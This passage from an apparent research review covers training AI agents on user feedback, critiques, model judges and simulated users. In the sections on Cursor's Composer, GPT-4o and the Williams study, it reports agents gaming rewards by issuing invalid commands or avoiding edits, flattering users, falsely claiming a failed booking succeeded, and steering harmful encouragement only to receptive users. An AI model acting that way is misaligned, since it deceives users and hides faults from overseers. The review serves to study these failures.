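Here p is the token's probability without the hint, p_hint is its probability with the hint, and q is its share of those four's total probability. The clip function limits the logarithm to between −1 and 1, so a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as −1 instead of −1.39. Without the limit, a few extreme values could destabilise training.

A poor hint can also destabilise training by pushing the model towards text that it would hardly ever write. The system therefore compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without each hint at each position in the response. It counts the tokens that appear in both sets, adds up the counts over the whole response, and uses the hint with the highest total. This rule favours hints that require modest changes, so it could reject a correct hint that requires a completely different answer.

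### About ten sessions, with simulated users

The main experiment used Qwen3-32B in place of real users. The model simulated three people who used the assistant for school mathematics: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Simple features defined these preferences: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the teaching assistant, and phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher.

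The simulated users never stated their preferences in their first message. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first response met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs. Mem0 and Cognee store information from past conversations without changing the model's weights.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
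|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints together worked better than either alone. Learning was slowest with hints alone, presumably because many replies contained no correction, so the model had less to learn from. This supports the claim that the two kinds of feedback complement each other, but not the claim that hints can replace scores.

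For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes. The student's separate model needed 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0, which keeps notes. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model, which could learn from all their sessions. However, the trained model doesn't need notes, which take up space in the prompt.

The choice of hint mattered a great deal. In a test with a larger agent, success took about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen by the overlap rule, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, and 15.8 with scores alone.

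Real people's preferences are harder to define than a minimum length, and people change their minds or give up. The ten-session figure is therefore best read as a measure of how quickly an agent learns simple, consistent preferences.

Wang and colleagues also tested step rewards on agents that weren't talking to users. The judge scored each action after seeing its result, such as a tool's output or the next screen, and training added this score to the outcome reward. An agent that used software tools to solve maths problems reached 0.25, compared with 0.19 with outcome rewards alone. An agent that operated desktop software reached 0.33 instead of 0.31, but it was tested on tasks it had trained on. Both gains required running a judge, and the desktop agent's gain is small enough to be chance.

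### Reports from live products

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on its customers' behaviour at a much larger scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The model learns from whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, which is evaluative feedback without words.

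Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on a wider range of user reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Cursor published in March 2026, the company turns these reactions into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. It tests each version before release to catch any loss of ability. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

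Cursor's results are evidence that feedback from ordinary use can improve an agent. But Cursor doesn't report margins of error, or how much of the improvement came from each kind of reaction. Dissatisfied follow-ups are written comments, but Cursor only counts these messages in its results, which doesn't show that the agent learned from what they said. Databricks' case study did use written comments, but the company derived them from expectations it had set in advance.

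Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in a live product, because users need working code and soon complain when they don't get it.

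### When users reward the wrong thing

That argument works only if users notice the problem and mind it. Some users are pleased by behaviour that developers are trying to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that praise in LMSYS often came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and encouraged the model when it complied. Training on all praise would reinforce this compliance.

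Ordinary users can also make a model worse without meaning to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

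Before the release, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. The company had no test for sycophancy at the time. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

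In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of ratings alone, using language models to play the users. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model to get more thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the agent tried to book a trip. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error but couldn't see the tool's output, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings to an agent that encouraged them.

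The agent could also learn to treat different users differently. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this agent, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

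Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples improved the agent's scores on the standard tests but otherwise had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about the reservation, but the agent then learned to talk users out of travelling.

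Both cases involve ratings more than critiques, and the second had no real users. A developer can at least learn what went wrong from a written complaint. But a flattered user has no complaint, and a user who wrongly believes that the flight is booked won't complain until later. Methods that learn from replies could therefore have the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model to maximise whatever the user privately values. They warn that the method can't by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

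Someone could also mislead a model deliberately. Wang and colleagues warn that false corrections or malicious instructions could poison an agent that learns from every conversation, and they call for stronger filtering. In a milder case, their simulated student wants to hide the use of AI from a teacher, so satisfying this user may not be a good goal.

### Consent and private information

WildChat's users agreed to share their logs in return for free access. Peng and colleagues believe that the data are properly anonymised, but they don't report testing this. Liu and colleagues mention the risk that a model trained on people's conversations will leak private information. The risk is greater for a personal assistant, which may learn one user's habits and confidential details. Wang and colleagues point out that this would make the trained model an attractive target for attackers. None of these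 studies measured how much private information a model retains.

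## How much human work remains

Users who correct an assistant during their own work spend no extra time giving feedback. In most other studies, someone had to read what the agent had done before commenting on it. The table shows how much of this work selected studies required. A blank means the researchers gave no figure.

| Study | Who gave the feedback | Pieces of feedback | Minutes each | Other human work |
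|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, improving agents | the researchers | 18 per round | under 5 | rewriting the game agent's prompt; checking 600 model outputs |
| Chen and colleagues (ILF), programs | hired annotators | 172 critiques | 27, including a correction | checking every critique |
| Chen and colleagues (ILF), summaries | hired annotators | 5,000 critiques | | |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, grid | 26 people, mostly students | 384 comments | | writing instructions for participants |
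| Shi and colleagues | trained operators | 2,668 spoken corrections | | recording demonstrations |
| Bansal and colleagues | experts | about 100 grades with explanations | | condensing the explanations into four criteria |
| Lightman and colleagues | human labellers | about 800,000 step labels | | |
| Baig and colleagues | 10 AI safety researchers | 540 sets of scores and notes | about 10, including discussion | writing and checking prompts |
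| Ye and Benton, lighter fine-tuning | Claude, in place of a person | 3,000 critiques with scores, plus 1,500 per update | | writing the grading prompt |

### Few comments can still take many hours

Zhu and colleagues spent less than five minutes on each trajectory they commented on for AutoLibra, so a round of 18 comments took less than 90 minutes, and three rounds took less than four and a half hours. But the comments produced only metrics, and for the puzzle game two of the researchers then rewrote the agent's prompt by hand. They don't report how long that took.

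People also checked 600 outputs from the models that interpreted the comments and rated the agents. At an assumed one minute each, the check would take ten hours, more than twice as long as writing the comments for three rounds. A developer using AutoLibra now could skip it, but would have to trust that the models work equally well on a different kind of agent.

For the experiments by Ye and Benton, the hours are hypothetical, because Claude did the grading. Their lighter fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 graded attempts. If a person took five minutes over each one, the total would be

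3,000 × 5 / 60 = 250 hours

or more than six weeks of full-time work. Each later update of the judge needed another 1,500 gradings, which adds 125 hours.

Five minutes per grading is also optimistic. Reading a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, which leaves one minute for a detailed critique and a score. At ten minutes each, the initial gradings would take 500 hours. This is still far less work than training directly on a person's scores, which would require 100,000 gradings. At five minutes each, those would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

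A method that learns a lot from each comment needs few comments, but it needs little labour only if people also spend little time on everything else, including reading attempts, choosing among judges and checking results. When Ye and Benton used rubrics for stories, the expert model wrote each rubric after reading ten attempts. But choosing the best rubrics took 800 graded attempts, and checking for over-optimisation took another 100 every 50 training steps. If a person graded these attempts at five minutes each, choosing the rubrics would take about 67 hours and each check just over eight hours.

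A large number of comments can also take little effort to give. The 2,668 corrections to the two-armed robot were short spoken commands, so each probably took a few seconds, although somebody had to watch the robot the whole time. Feedback is harder to get when it requires expertise. Almost anyone can tell a robot to move left, but very few people can assess a plan for an AI alignment experiment.

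### What an hour of feedback buys

Critiques are supposed to take less work than demonstrations. This is plausible for a long web task but less so for a two-sentence summary, which a person might rewrite as quickly as criticise. Nobody seems to have timed the same people writing critiques, ranking outputs and giving demonstrations for the same task. The study of comparative remarks to a robot timed two of these kinds of feedback, and found remarks more time-efficient than preferences.

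Critiques could also compete with rankings elsewhere, judging by how people spend their time. A reviewer has to read an attempt before judging it, and ranking requires reading at least two. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers working alone had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes for each. In that time they read the proposal, gave it three scores, ranked it against two others and could add notes. If reading takes up most of those six minutes, adding a sentence about what is wrong would take little extra time.

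A few studies report enough to estimate the human time behind each percentage point of improvement:

| Experiment | Human time counted | Gain in success rate | Time per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLibra, puzzle game | under 4.5 hours | 19 points | under 15 minutes |
| AutoLibra, web agent | under 4.5 hours | 5 points | under an hour |
| ILF, programs | about 77 hours | 10 points | almost 8 hours |

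These figures don't show that AutoLibra is more efficient than ILF, since the tasks and models differed. The puzzle-game figure also leaves out the time the engineers spent rewriting the prompt, which may well have been longer than the time they spent commenting. The web-agent figure is more complete, because the researchers used the metrics to choose training data automatically.

For ILF, the calculation assumes 27 minutes for each of the 172 critiques. That overstates the work, because the 27 minutes also included writing a corrected program, and the method needed only 44 of those corrections. But it also leaves out the time researchers spent on checks and the time annotators spent on work the researchers discarded. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on the annotators' corrected programs instead, it gained 7 points. Without separate times for critiques and corrections, we can't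 tell which was the better use of annotators' time.

### Model critics and human reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports. They no longer had to find every bug themselves, but they still had to check whether the bugs it reported were real.

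CriticGPT is very old by the field's standards, and later critics often work without a human partner. For example, the judge that Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained on human critiques scores answers by itself during training. This saves much more time, but nobody removes the false complaints before they affect the agent.

### Can models judge research as experts do?

A program can test code, but judging a research proposal still depends largely on expert opinion. TASTE (Baig et al., August 2026), which tests how well models judge AI safety proposals, shows how hard it is for a model to replace that opinion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the expert in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. It reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and got 48% at its lowest.

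The other leading models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so none did clearly better than guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models at general agent tasks. With so few pairs, a difference of several points between models can easily be luck.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they had strong confidence. In reply to a reader's question, one of the benchmark's developers agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. (Baig and colleagues didn't let the models discuss anything, on the grounds that a good reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well.)

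The models made some of their mistakes because they focused on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to do this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure and its overall score imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

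Baig and colleagues tried to fix such mistakes by showing models some expert feedback, which helped some models but not others. Judging by the models' written justifications, they often looked for shortcuts in the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

Even this small benchmark took 90 person-hours of expert time, or about an hour for each of its 92 usable pairs. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each of 45 questions. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion. Much of this time went on judgements that the benchmark left out because the researchers were unsure or saw little difference in quality.

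Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. Each designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's attempts each cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's.

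TASTE and TasteVal measure different abilities, so these results don't contradict each other. To do well on TASTE, a model has to predict which untested proposal an expert will prefer. In TasteVal, it can test an idea and try another if the first fails, and the final score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers can therefore probably delegate more work to models where results are measurable than where an expert's view is the only standard.

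### Close scores in the wrong order

A model judge can give scores close to people's and still provide poor training feedback. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of scientific proposals, GPT-4.1's scores were closer to a human panel's average than individual reviewers' scores were. But the AI judges' rankings of proposals that addressed the same research question matched the panel's less well than an individual reviewer's did.

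GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so a judge with small errors can still reward the wrong attempt. Suppose a human panel gives three plans scores of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and an automated judge gives them 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0. The judge is never wrong by more than 0.4 points, but GRPO would reward the worst plan and penalise the best. A developer who wants to replace human grading should check both the size of the judge's errors and whether it ranks attempts at the same task as people would.

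Treating agreement between models as evidence that they are right is also risky. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled 90 items, partly according to whether a scientific question had been substantially resolved. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, about three times the kappa between the two human raters. One of the raters was not an expert, which may explain some of their disagreement. Still, a developer who measured only how often the models agreed would have greatly overestimated how well they match people.

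### Simulated users are too easy to work with

Language models can also play the people an agent works for, since few developers can ask real users to have thousands of practice conversations. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes the task by testing the same GPT-5.5 agent with different customers in τ-bench, the customer service test. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when a leading commercial model played the customer, which cut the failure rate by more than half.

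Companies train language models to be helpful and explicit, while real users can be vague, impatient or unwilling to answer questions, so a model playing the user can make the agent's task easier. However, two small open models made the task harder when they played the customer, and the agent's success rate was 15 to 16 points lower than with real people.

Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on real conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote a message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to imitate 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or ignoring a request for clarification. The agent's success rate with this and other purpose-built simulators was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real people.

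Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. The simulator also writes private thoughts before it replies. Another model turned these thoughts and the reply into advice for the agent, and self-distillation from that advice improved the results further. All nine test users were models, so the gains might be smaller with people.

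Simulated users also tend to behave alike. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, tried to make them imitate particular people. One model generated a description of the user's task and habits from a real conversation, and a second model simulated the user from that description. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how closely the simulated user's behaviour matched the real person's.

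The first descriptions led to an average score of only 3.41. Models then compared the simulated conversations with the real ones and wrote feedback on what the descriptions had missed. After ten rounds of revision, the score reached 6.10, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The feedback made the simulated users more realistic, but they were still far from perfect copies. The method also needs a real conversation with each person before it can imitate them.

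These results are another reason to be cautious about estimates of human effort based on simulated users, such as the roughly ten sessions that the assistant in *OpenClaw-RL* needed.

### Errors that the reviewer can't see

All these ways of saving time assume that someone can recognise good work given enough time to read it. Ye and Benton make this assumption explicit. They study cases where an expert could judge any single attempt but not all of them, and leave aside work too difficult for any person to judge.

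More comments don't help if the reviewer can't see the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent writes plans for experiments, and many contain a subtle statistical mistake. A reviewer who doesn't notice it might praise those plans for being clear and ambitious. A judge trained on 3,000 such critiques would learn to praise the same plans, and the agent would learn to write more of them. The theory of learning from comments assumes that feedback isn't biased in this way.

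Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the researchers' discussions and found that some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. A second reviewer can correct this kind of mistake in a conversation. Other disagreements were about how well a technique would work, which two people can discuss at length without finding out who is right.

Better judges may not solve this either. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less closely than they agreed with one another on only one of six qualities, soundness. The experts also disagreed most among themselves about soundness, so the human feedback developers have for correcting the judge is least reliable where the judge is weakest.

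People may contribute little where an objective test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

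The three researchers deliberately chose problems that public benchmarks can measure. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement may let errors through. The only way to find an error on such tasks may be to do the work and see what happens. In *TasteVal*, one attempt at a research problem could use up to 40 hours on a powerful GPU, or run for up to five days.
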